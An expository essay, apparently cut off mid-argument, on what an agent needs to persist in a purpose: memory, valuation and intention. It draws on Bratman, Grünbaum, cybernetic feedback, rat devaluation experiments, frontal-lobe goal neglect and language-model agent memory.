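# What an Agent Needs in Order to Persist in a Purpose over Time

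## What does it mean to have a purpose and keep it?

Persistence in a purpose is the ability to keep pursuing one end through interruptions, distractions and changes of circumstance, and to stop once the end is reached. Even an ordinary errand involves most of the difficulties. Philosophers study this ability as diachronic or temporally extended agency. Psychologists study part of it as memory for delayed intentions, and computer scientists have tried since the 1980s to build this ability into machines.

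A commuter decides at breakfast to stop at a bookshop on her way home and buy a novel. She hardly thinks about it during the workday. At half past five she leaves the office, turns toward the bookshop instead of home, buys the book and then goes home. The Copenhagen philosopher Thor Grünbaum, who gives this example in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, points out the oddity that she never decides a second time. She takes up the errand without reconsidering her reasons for it, yet stopping at the shop is as much her own rational act as if she had just thought the matter through.

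### What she stored, what she wanted and what she settled

During the day the commuter carried some information with her, roughly *bookshop, after work, novel*. This is a *goal representation*, meaning stored information about what the agent is to bring about. It counts as one whether or not it influences action, since the same information can sit in a head or on a piece of paper and do nothing. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) founded the modern philosophy of action, illustrated this with an example that Michael Thompson retells in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998). A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. The two lists may agree word for word, but if list and basket fail to match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. The commuter's stored information works like the shopper's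 list, but its wording doesn't make it work that way.

The commuter also wanted the book. *Valuation* is the process that ranks outcomes or actions as better or worse for the agent when it chooses. Chandra Sripada (2026) argues in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that people compare very different goods, such as food, money, safety and leisure, on a single scale and choose the option with the highest value. The scale has to measure how much each good is worth to them, not just rank the goods, so that a lot of one can outweigh a little of another. At half past five the commuter has sore feet, a bus to catch and a novel to look forward to. On this view, she goes to the shop if the novel is worth more to her than the early bus. Sripada presents this as an empirical hypothesis, which could turn out to be false for some kinds of choice.

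A person can want something without settling on it. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that someone may rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing that she cannot do both. She could not rationally intend both with the same knowledge. He also notes that people sometimes settle on one of several options that attract them equally. Suppose a commuter can walk to either of two bookshops that are equally good and equally near. Her preferences don't determine which one to choose, but once she picks one, she can ask a friend to meet her there. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, philosophers largely agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense in which a person wants to do her tedious duty.

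An *intention* is a state that settles what the agent will do, and the agent does not reopen the question at every later choice. Reopening it is *reconsideration*. *Commitment* is an intention's resistance to being dropped, together with the conditions under which the agent may drop it. The commuter has to reconsider if she hears at noon that the shop has burned down, but not if she hears that it also sells postcards. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) counts resistance to reconsideration among the defining features of intention, and his planning theory treats intentions as parts of stable, partial plans that guide later reasoning.

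None of these terms means quite the same as *purpose*. A purpose is an end that selects, corrects and stops an agent's behaviour over time, rather than one merely described somewhere in the agent. The errand selects the left turn over the right and corrects her route if the shop has moved. It also stops her once the novel is in her bag, so she does not go back for another copy.

### What can last, and what can lapse

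To call an agent "persistent" leaves open what persists. It might be the agent itself, its information or its purpose, and these come apart.

An agent can persist without keeping its purpose. A man who wakes after an accident with no idea who he is or what he was working on is still the same living man, though he has lost his knowledge and his projects. The change can also be less violent. In *Agency and time*, Ferrero (2022) observes that over a long enough period, a person can remain continuous with her earlier self while her practical outlook (her cares, values and preferences) changes massively.

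Information can outlast both an agent and his purpose, as when a shopping list remains in a dead man's coat pocket. A more troubling case is when the agent and the information both last but the purpose does not. *Beyond Deliberation*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a woman who has settled on a career. Over the following months she never reconsiders and receives no decisive news, but when the plan next comes up, it no longer motivates her as it did. She could presumably still say what the plan was. *Beyond Deliberation* attributes such changes to the slow reworking of memories while the agent is at rest.

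Grünbaum takes a harsher case from Christopher Nolan's film *Memento*. Its hero, Leonard Shelby, cannot form new long-term memories and leaves himself written notes. He finds a note to find a man and kill him, but can't tell whether it records an intention of his, an intention he has already carried out, or an order meant for somebody else. He has to work out what the note means and decide again what to do. For Grünbaum, the fact that Shelby still has the note but has lost the commitment shows that keeping a representation of an action is different from staying committed to it. The commuter, by contrast, has been committed to her errand all day. When she remembers it, she becomes actively committed again rather than recalling a fact about her earlier decision.

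A purpose might outlast both the agent and its information, though this is the weakest of the cases. Suppose the master mason of a cathedral dies and his drawings burn. His successor looks at the half-built nave, sees what it is for and continues building. One could reply that the walls preserved the information, or that the successor formed a new purpose with the same content. Both replies are reasonable, and choosing between them requires a view on whether a purpose needs an owner who carries it in memory.

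### The claim that persistence takes all three

The claim examined here is that *persistence in a purpose requires memory, valuation and intention together*. Memory retains the goal, valuation gives it weight against the alternatives, and intention keeps it settled. Ferrero's similar list of what it takes to organise action over time includes reasonably reliable expectations about the future, memories of facts and events, a grasp of how to divide a stretch of time into steps, and desires or cares that are fairly stable and not tied to the present. Ferrero adds the capacity to plan, as a distinctive feature of human agency.

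People who study action disagree about this claim, though it sounds plausible. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) lays out the two sides. On what it calls the proximal conception, an agent only ever decides what to do next. The agent continues a long project because the rewards in its surroundings remain stable, and memory matters only as a source of information about the options and their value. Sripada's valuationism, which holds that value representations consulted at each decision drive action, is a proximal view. On the distal conception, an agent can decide now what to do much later, and memory also preserves that decision against passing moods and temptations.

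The paper's test case is a disagreeable task that someone must finish before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the risk that something will get in the way grows. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it, and the paper argues that models built only on immediate choices fail to explain how. If the proximal conception can explain this, the three-part claim is false, because memory and valuation would be enough.

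The word "requires" is also ambiguous. It might mean that all three are needed *by definition*. Anyone can make the claim true by refusing to call an end a purpose unless the agent has valued, intended and remembered it, but this doesn't explain how any agent works. Similarly, the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) holds that an agent must by definition persist and interact coherently over time, and explains on that basis why agents need memory. An end that selects, corrects and stops behaviour could in principle do so by any means, so whether a purpose requires all three remains an open question.

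Or the requirement might hold *only for creatures with limited time and unstable motives*. This fits Bratman's reasons for why people have intentions. Thinking takes people time, so they are not what he calls "frictionless deliberators", and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Ferrero suggests imagining agents who lack some of these limits. Suppose the commuter could instantly recalculate the best course of action at every moment, and her preferences never wavered. She would turn left at half past five because turning left came out best, just as it had at breakfast. Neither her intention nor any memory of forming it would affect that choice. But she might still need intentions to coordinate with other people, even with no shortage of time. The friend meeting her at one of two equally good shops still needs to know which one, and no amount of calculation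 can break the tie.

### Three mechanisms or three jobs

Memory, valuation and intention could be separate mechanisms, so that an agent might lose one and keep the others, or they could be roles that a single mechanism fills. Bratman regards intentions as distinctive states of mind that do not reduce to desires and beliefs. Many philosophers have tried to reduce them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys these attempts. Donald Davidson came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable, which would make it a kind of valuation. Others treat an intention as a desire combined with a belief about means, or as a belief about what one is going to do. The example of the two equally good bookshops counts against Davidson's version, since the commuter can choose one without judging it better, but it does not obviously count against the others.

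Memory and valuation are also hard to separate. The University of Copenhagen (2022), reporting on research by Grünbaum and colleagues, describes a mathematical model in which intentions race one another to be remembered. An intention runs faster the better it matches the surroundings and the more it matters to the person. If that is right, the commuter's wish for the novel helps her remember the errand as she passes the shop, so valuation influences her before she weighs anything. *Beyond Deliberation* proposes that the brain's replay of past experience changes the value attached to a stored intention, and so how strongly it influences the agent. It treats the far-sighted intentions of planning theory and the near-sighted values of valuationism as parts of one system. Intentions still have a distinct role in that system, which is to screen out options that conflict with what the agent has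 already settled, including some that she would value highly if she considered them.

Designers of artificial agents can separate the three parts more sharply. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an intention consists of a target and a persistence condition, which specifies how long the intention stays in force. It can lie dormant, as the commuter's does at eleven in the morning, and still be one of the agent's standing commitments. A separate appraisal process works out what the present situation means for behaviour, and a further operation computes how strongly each commitment should drive action now. Even here the separation is incomplete, because the standing intentions feed into the appraisal. Describing the parts separately in a theory also shows only that an agent *could* have them separately. Better evidence that people do would be a person who has lost one of the three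 and kept the other two. Whether an agent needs all three is a separate question, and an agent that kept its purpose while lacking one of them would show that it doesn't.

### How a language-model agent works

Some candidates for such a case are artificial. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. By itself it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes such models as "stateless text processors". Developers turn one into a *language-model agent* by running it in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model a text, and the model replies with either a message or a request to use a *tool*, for instance to run a command or search the web. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, on the company's coding agent, explains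 that every new message goes to the model along with the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls. The text therefore grows towards the limit of the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can use in one call. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Anything that has to outlast the window goes into an *external memory*, usually files or a database, from which the agent fetches what it needs. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends a tree of files that the agent loads at the right time. It also notes that Claude users used to save things to memory by hand, but saving is now automatic.

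*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) compares the context window to working memory, retrieval from outside to memory for facts, and behaviour instilled by further training to memory for skills. Memory for commitments, in Grünbaum's sense, has no obvious counterpart in this comparison. An agent sent to buy the novel would hold the errand as a line of text, which the model would read afresh at every call. This seems closer to Shelby's position than to the commuter's, although training may have given the model a disposition, which Shelby lacks, to act on such lines.

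Many things besides purpose can persist in an agent system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists conversation state, tasks that pause and resume, records of past encounters, learned procedures, changes in the surroundings, and permissions. Purpose is not on the list. Resumable tasks come closest to it, and permissions are perhaps the furthest from it, since a password issued for one job may still work long after the job is over. The paper recommends reporting the persistence of each item separately. It finds much stronger public evidence that these agents can complete bounded tasks than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

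## How does purposive behaviour differ from behaviour that merely continues?

What happens when something gets in the way is a better test of purpose than duration. A paused task or an old password can last for years in a computer without any purpose lasting with it. James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, makes the point by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card forever and never pass round the edge. Romeo heads for Juliet in just as straight a line, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way.

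James makes the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water lodge under an upturned jar, although a short dip to the rim would free them. A frog trapped there bumps against the glass, explores, and eventually swims down and out under the rim. James sums up the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means". When conditions change, Romeo and the frog change what they do to reach the same end, whereas the filings just come to rest somewhere else. James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the mark of a mind.

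Physiologists of the time were already applying this idea in experiments on frogs. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. If they then amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism could not do this, since a shotgun's trigger does not fire the second barrel when the first is empty. They concluded that the frog's spinal cord was acting for a purpose.

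James reports their argument without endorsing it, and there is reason to be careful, because a second reflex, set off whenever the irritation continues, would produce the same wiping. James describes the frog's defensive movements as almost as regular as a jumping-jack's. He also concedes that an observer who looks only for suitable means would find intelligence in a blink that keeps out a cinder, just as in a run to catch a train. His criterion easily excludes the filings, but it does not clearly separate reflexes from purposive behaviour.

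### Purpose as the correction of error

James explained the fixed end by the agent's idea of it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to explain purpose without such an idea. They classified behaviour by an object's observable interactions with its surroundings, ignoring what was inside the object, so that the classification would apply equally to animals and machines.

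"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, which excludes a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A clock runs in good order and has a purpose for its makers, but its own behaviour is not purposeful because its movement doesn't lead towards any particular final condition. The same would apply to an AI system that someone simply left running. The behaviour of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful.

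Rosenblueth and colleagues have in mind a mechanism called *negative feedback*. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light. It uses the light to measure how far off course it is, turns to reduce that error, and then measures again. They call behaviour of this kind teleological. Scientists distrusted that word because it suggested that a future event could cause a present one, but the error that steers the machine exists in the present.

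Feedback can also go wrong when a machine overshoots and then overcorrects, swinging more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes the same problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their lips, until the water spills. Prediction helps with moving targets, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Some purposeful movements are too fast for any correction. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly to adjust its aim by sight, although it presumably needed to see the frog before it struck.

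This account is more exact than James's, but it leaves out some of what made Romeo interesting. A torpedo that corrects its heading is still following one method, so it won't go round a breakwater.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions. He pointed out that, on their account, a motionless object "behaves" as long as the things around it are moving. He also complained that they never define "correlation", which their notion of a goal depends on. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost any two things do, so any place where an object comes to rest could be called its goal. He also imagined a torpedo attached by its nose to a ship's cable. As the ship hauls it in, the cable corrects every deviation until the torpedo hits the hull, so this torpedo would be purposeful by their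 definition.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their paper. They dismissed some as verbal and criticised him for offering no account of purpose of his own. They also argued from the example of a car chasing a man, which looks the same whether a person or a mechanism is driving. Taylor's rejoinder, printed with the other two papers in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, explained purpose by the agent's desires and beliefs, which he allowed could be unconscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he never thought about it.

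The towed torpedo seems to me the weaker of his objections, because the ship supplies the energy and the torpedo's behaviour is therefore passive.

The question about goals is harder to answer. If any resting place can count as a goal, something other than the behaviour has to determine which one is the goal. Later critics added the case of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat has a purpose, but there is no mouse to correlate with its behaviour or provide an error signal.

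### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defended a version of the feedback account in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). As Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel wanted it to cover a tadpole's growth into a frog as well as deliberate human action, so he could not require beliefs or desires. He identified goal-directed systems by two marks instead. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. *Persistence* means that it stays directed at the goal despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. His standard example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent.

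A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, and rolls back if someone nudges it. Unless "changes inside it" is read strictly enough to exclude the marble, it has both marks of purposive behaviour, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

Nagel's repair was to add a condition called orthogonality, which he took from Gerd Sommerhoff and which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the response that compensates for it must be able to vary independently, so that some arrangement of parts is needed to coordinate them. A thermostat meets this condition because someone could cut the wire between it and the boiler, and the house would go on losing heat without the boiler responding. In the bowl, the marble's displacement determines the returning force by simple physical law, so there is no such connection to cut.

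The thermostat therefore still counts as purposive under the revised marks, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the marks are for. It corrects the temperature on both cold and mild days. But if the boiler breaks, it keeps signalling for heat, and it will never close a window. In this respect it resembles the filings pressing against the card.

The digger wasp is a more awkward case. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched one bring a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leave it at the entrance, go in alone to inspect, and come out to drag the cricket inside. Each time Fabre moved the cricket a little way during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. The wasp shows both marks if its goal is a cricket at the entrance, since it returns the cricket there from wherever Fabre leaves it. But if the goal is a cricket in the burrow, persisting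 in the routine prevents the wasp from succeeding. Fabre also found wasps that gave up the inspection after a few repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in, though writers often use the story to show that insects are mindless.

Others have tried to repair the account by appealing to what is inside the system. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program guides a goal-directed process to an endpoint that halts it. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but isn't goal-directed, and that people judge whether an animal has a goal without seeing its program. Okasha rejects the second objection because how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. Andrew Woodfield took desire as the central case and extended the notion of a goal to inner states that resemble it. His account excludes the marble, but Nagel saw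 no useful resemblance between a desire and the genetic material of a tadpole.

Experiments can help identify the goal of a behaviour. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Light and oxygen normally vary together, so an observer cannot tell which of them the plankton are keeping constant. An experimenter with an artificial light can vary one without the other. Wright concluded that the goal was constant light, even though this was not what benefited the plankton.

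### When the reward is no longer worth having

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson applied this approach to the rewards that animals work for. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, the experimenter makes a reward unwanted and observes whether the behaviour that earned it stops. Adams and Dickinson taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind whether they pressed or not. Then, with the lever out of reach, they let some rats eat the earned food and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. They did the same to other rats with the free food. Each group came to refuse the food that had preceded its illness.

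Finally the lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced food. If it had still delivered the spoiled pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty. Without them, the rat could only use what it already knew, that pressing had earned this food and that this food was now disgusting. The rats whose earned food had been spoiled pressed less than the rats whose free food had been spoiled. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference, and pressing must have depended on what the food was now worth to the rat.

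Adams then found that this dependence could disappear with practice. Rats that had trained for much longer kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual, and reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that changes with the value of its outcome. Long training does not always have this effect. The effect also depends on how presses earn food, and experimenters have struggled to reproduce it in people.

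The overtrained rat is the clearest case of behaviour that continues after its purpose has gone. It can reach the lever from any corner of the cage and return if someone pushes it away, so its behaviour would meet Nagel's criteria if pressing were the goal. The rat would eventually stop because it was getting no reward, but it already had a reason not to press before it began.

### A measure of goal-directedness

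Goal-directedness might also come in degrees. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), quantifies how much ascribing goals helps with prediction.

Someone first chooses the decisions to examine and a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome. An agent pursuing those values might be skilled or clumsy, so the method considers every level of success that is possible in the situation. For each level it takes the policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation) that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. It then finds which of these policies best predicts the agent's actual behaviour, and compares that prediction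 with a blind guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $\pi'$ ranges over the candidate policies. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information that decision $D$ depends on, and $|D|$ is the number of available actions.

A mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best candidate policy does the same, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the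 same score, because the measure depends on how closely the behaviour is tied to the cheese's location and not on whether the mouse approaches or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would distinguish the two cases.

A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time. Its goal-directedness measured against the cheese is zero, which is the right result. But measured against its own final position it scores 0.69, because a utility function that rewards being on the left predicts its behaviour perfectly. More generally, if any utility function is allowed, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model against the text it produces would tell us little.

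The score also depends on how hard the goal is. One experiment used a simulated grid of four squares by ten, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. As the goal grew from one square to as many as four, and so became easier, the best possible policy scored lower against the stated goal. This is reasonable, since success at something easy is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the method could search for its own utility function, because the agent was heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the stated one described its behaviour better.

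The measure cannot tell the two kinds of rat apart during training, since they get the same score if they press at the same rate in the same situations. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. A rat whose movements affect the food only through the lever will therefore look at least as intent on the lever as on the food. This result is useful because it implies that an agent with a goal for next week must already show signs of direction tomorrow, but it leaves open whether the rat cares about the food at all. A low score is not conclusive either, because the experimenter may have measured the wrong thing. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that coincide with them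 in familiar conditions.

### Three ways to intervene

One test is to block the usual route. An agent acting on a purpose should then take another. If the commuter finds the street to the bookshop closed, she walks round the block, as the frog swims round the rim of the jar. A failure to reroute is harder to interpret, because the agent may have no other route or may not know of one. The experimenter therefore has to leave open an alternative that the agent could find and use.

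One test is to make the outcome worthless. Purposive behaviour should then stop before the agent has tried the outcome again and been disappointed. The agent must know about the change, which is why Adams and Dickinson checked that their rats refused the food. It may also have another reason to continue. A commuter who still goes to the shop after learning that the novel is terrible might simply enjoy bookshops. It is unclear how to apply this test to a thermostat, because turning the dial changes its target, but no temperature was ever worth anything to it. Anyone who regards valuing an outcome as a cause of action will take that as a reason to deny that the thermostat has a purpose, while Nagel would probably have said that the test was flawed.

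Purposive behaviour should stop when its goal is complete. The most informative test is to have someone other than the agent complete it, because a fixed routine also ends when it runs out of steps. If a friend slips the novel into the commuter's bag at lunch and tells her so, she has no reason to go to the shop. A wasp that kept hunting for a cricket after an experimenter had stocked its burrow would be following its routine even though the goal had been met. Some goals, such as keeping the blood at 90 per cent water, are never finished. For these, the corrective activity should pause while the condition holds and resume when it lapses. A thermostat does this, even though it cannot find another way to heat the house when the boiler breaks.

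## Is remembering a goal enough to be governed by it?

Adams's overtrained rats kept working for food they no longer wanted. People can fail in the opposite way, by knowing what they have to do and not doing it. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria described patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, who were told to raise a hand when a light came on. A patient might see the light, say "I must raise my hand!" and make no attempt to raise it. Alan Baddeley described another patient, who had scissors and string and was told not to cut the string yet. He started cutting at once. When someone pointed out the mistake, he said he knew he wasn't to cut it, and carried on cutting.

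These patients could put the goal into words, so their representation of it was intact, but it did not affect what they did with their hands. Baddeley, Duncan and Emslie retell both cases in *The central executive component of working memory*, a report on research at Cambridge in the early 1990s. They explain that such errors were hard to study because nobody could predict when one would occur, so the Cambridge group looked for a task in which they would happen more often.

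### A rule that people could recite but did not follow

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, call it *goal neglect* when a person disregards a task requirement that she has understood and still remembers. To her, it seems as though the requirement had slipped her mind.

In their letter-monitoring task, pairs of letters or digits appear side by side on a screen, with thirteen pairs in a trial and each pair shown for a fifth of a second. The participant has to read aloud the letters on one side only and ignore the digits. The words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT indicate which side to start on. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign flashes in the centre. A plus means that she should watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus means the left. She has to switch sides on half the trials.

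The Cambridge report gives results for 90 adults aged 29 to 47. The experimenters divided the first twelve trials into three sets of four. To pass a set, a participant had to get at least one switch trial and one no-switch trial right, because someone who ignored the sign would get the no-switch trials right anyway. Most people picked the task up quickly, and 73 passed two or three sets. Fifteen passed none. They were all ignoring the sign, and fourteen of them stayed on the side where they had started.

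Baddeley and colleagues took steps to rule out forgetting. After a practice trial, they asked each participant what to do on seeing a plus and on seeing a minus. If the answer was wrong, they repeated the rule and gave more practice until it was right. Two pieces of paper stayed on the table throughout, one marked PLUS on the participant's right and one marked MINUS on the left. After the twelve trials, they asked for the rule again, and everyone stated it correctly, including the fifteen who had never followed it.

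To test whether the fifteen couldn't switch sides in the time available, the experimenters drew more attention to the sign in the next twelve trials. Half of all the participants had to say after each trial which sign they had seen, which side they had watched and whether they had been right. Seven of the fifteen soon began to follow the rule and kept to it for the rest of the session. In a further experiment with 41 people in their sixties, the experimenters eventually pointed out each mistake, and by the end every participant was using the sign correctly, so they had been able to follow the rule all along.

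Brain damage made neglect much more common. Five of seven patients with injuries largely confined to the frontal lobes failed all three sets, compared with one in six of the healthy adults. Neglect was also more common among people who did badly on a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles.

A later experiment found neglect in a larger share of cases. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012), Duncan, Schramm and colleagues taught 88 people two tasks with five rules each, and began the tasks only when the participants could state every rule. They counted a rule as neglected if someone responded correctly less than a quarter of the time when it applied. This happened in 28 per cent of cases, and in 65 per cent of those the person could still state the rule at the end. In the rest, people may have forgotten the rule.

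These results show that a person can understand a rule, remember it and be able to follow it, yet not follow it. They are weaker evidence about persistence, because most of the people who neglected the sign had never begun to obey it. People who got one set right very rarely failed in later sets. The difficulty seems to be in getting an instruction to control behaviour at all. According to Duncan and colleagues, people neglect a rule more often when the instructions contain more rules, even if they know that the extra ones won't apply in the coming trials. The order of the instructions can matter too. When the Cambridge group added a second task, pressing a key whenever a dot appeared, participants missed about twice as many dots if they had heard about the dots last, although they could all describe the dot rule afterwards. But the groups were small, and the order did not affect how often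 people neglected the plus or minus sign.

### Errands that nobody prompts

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess provide better evidence about keeping a goal after adopting it. Their paper *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes three people with head injuries that involved the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a variety of tests designed to detect frontal damage.

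Shallice and Burgess then gave them two tests, each made up of several simple tasks. In one, the patients had to run errands on a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding the information they needed to send a postcard, while spending as little as possible. In the other, they had to divide their time between six tasks. The tests lasted between fifteen and thirty minutes, and no one told the patients when to move on. All three had severe difficulties, typically because they spent too long on one task and left too little time for the others.

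Shallice and Burgess concluded that neither poor memory nor lack of motivation could explain this. They argued that the patients could not reactivate an intention after a delay unless something in front of them signalled it. A half-finished puzzle signals that there is more of it to do, but not that five other tasks are waiting.

*Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* (Cullen, Brennan and colleagues, 2016) compared prompted and unprompted switching between tasks. Twelve healthy adults lay in a brain scanner and played four simple games, each of which they had to play twice in five minutes. In some runs they decided when to change games, and in others the researcher told them, but the games and button presses were the same. An area at the front of the right prefrontal cortex was more active just before switches that participants had to initiate themselves. This was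 a pilot study, and all the participants did the task perfectly, so it doesn't show what happens when that area fails.

Good scores on an intelligence test can hide a loss, which is one reason for caution about the three patients. Burgess also worked with Baddeley and colleagues on three frontal patients with IQs between 126 and 130 on the Wechsler scale, which averages many kinds of question and gives credit for old knowledge. On a test made up entirely of new problems, they scored 87, 99 and 109. We therefore can't assume that such patients have lost only their ability to keep to their goals.

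Not every failure outside the clinic comes from a neglected goal. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* describes an accountant known as EVR, who kept an IQ of over 130 after surgery on his frontal lobes but took hours over simple everyday tasks. Such people may do better in tests because tests supply clear rules and requirements that daily life lacks. But *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* mentions an architect with frontal damage who did well on a wide range of tests but retired because he could no longer produce designs. His trouble may have been in working out what to do, rather than in doing what he had decided.

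### Remembering that there is something to do

Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for carrying out a delayed intention at the right moment without being asked, in contrast to *retrospective memory*, the recall of past events or facts, usually in answer to a question. Diekelmann, Wilhelm and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep Improves Prospective Remembering by Facilitating Spontaneous-Associative Retrieval Processes*, divide prospective memory into remembering *that* one must do something and remembering *what* it is. A commuter who meant to stop at a bookshop might walk straight home and remember it only when her husband asks. Or she might stop outside the office, sure that she had an errand but unable to recall what it was.

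Brain damage can produce either failure. Patients with prefrontal lesions tend to forget that they had something to do, but can say what it was when prompted. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, typically know that they had something to do but cannot recall what it was. Diekelmann and colleagues warn that the anatomical division is less clear than this, because there is more than one way to remember that one has something to do. People can watch for the right moment, which takes attention, or the moment itself can bring the intention to mind because the two are linked in memory. The hippocampus contributes to this second kind of remembering.

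In their own experiment, 35 young adults learned twenty pairs of words late one evening. The experimenters told them that the first word of some pairs would appear two days later during another task, in which they had to decide whether strings of letters were real words. When they spotted one, they were to press the space bar and type its partner, without being reminded. Half the participants slept that night and half stayed awake, and everyone slept the following night. All the sleepers spotted at least one of the words, but only half of the others did. Among those who spotted any, the sleepers typed the right partner 71 per cent of the time and the others 49 per cent. Someone who pressed the space bar but had nothing to type had remembered that there was something to do but not what it was. Sleep helped with both kinds of remembering.

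*Automaticity and Control in Prospective Memory* (Gilbert, Hadjipavlou and Raoelison, 2013) presents a computer model of how a cue can trigger a stored intention. The simulated participant sees two letters and presses a left or right button to show which side has the capital. If both are the same letter, as in "a A", it should press a middle button instead. One pathway links the letters to the left and right responses, and a competing pathway links them to the middle response. A separate unit represents deliberate monitoring and can strengthen the pathway to the middle response.

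With the monitoring unit switched off, the model still pressed the middle button on some of the trials that called for it, so a cue can trigger an intention without monitoring. More monitoring reduced misses but slowed ordinary responses, as it does in people. When the model missed a cue, it nearly always gave the correct ordinary response. A missed intention therefore looks like competent work on something else, just as a commuter who forgets to stop at the bookshop looks like someone walking home as usual.

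Thomas Goschke and Julius Kuhl (1993) reported evidence that intending to do something changes how people store it, which would suggest that memory for intentions is a special kind of memory. They had people memorise two short descriptions of everyday activities, such as setting a table, and told them which one they would later perform. Before the performance, people recognised words from that description faster than words from the other. This is called the *intention superiority effect*.

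The effect shows that intended actions are easier to bring to mind, but it is doubtful how much that helps people do them. Gilbert and colleagues discuss later experiments in which people who missed a cue and made the ordinary response were faster than on trials with no cue. This can count as intention superiority, yet it occurs when people have failed to do what they intended. At least part of the speedup may also have a simpler explanation. In one experiment, responses were already faster on the trials before a miss than on those before a success, which suggests that people had stopped monitoring for the cue and were just doing the main task.

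### Grünbaum's argument for a memory of commitments

The experiments are about failures. Grünbaum starts from the ordinary case in which nothing goes wrong, and argues that it already requires more than a stored description of the goal. His argument has five steps:

1. People often resume or begin a postponed action without deciding on it again. Someone who breaks off assembling IKEA furniture for lunch just goes back to it afterwards.
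2. A record such as "I decided to finish the wardrobe after lunch" states a fact about the past. It leaves open whether to finish the wardrobe now.
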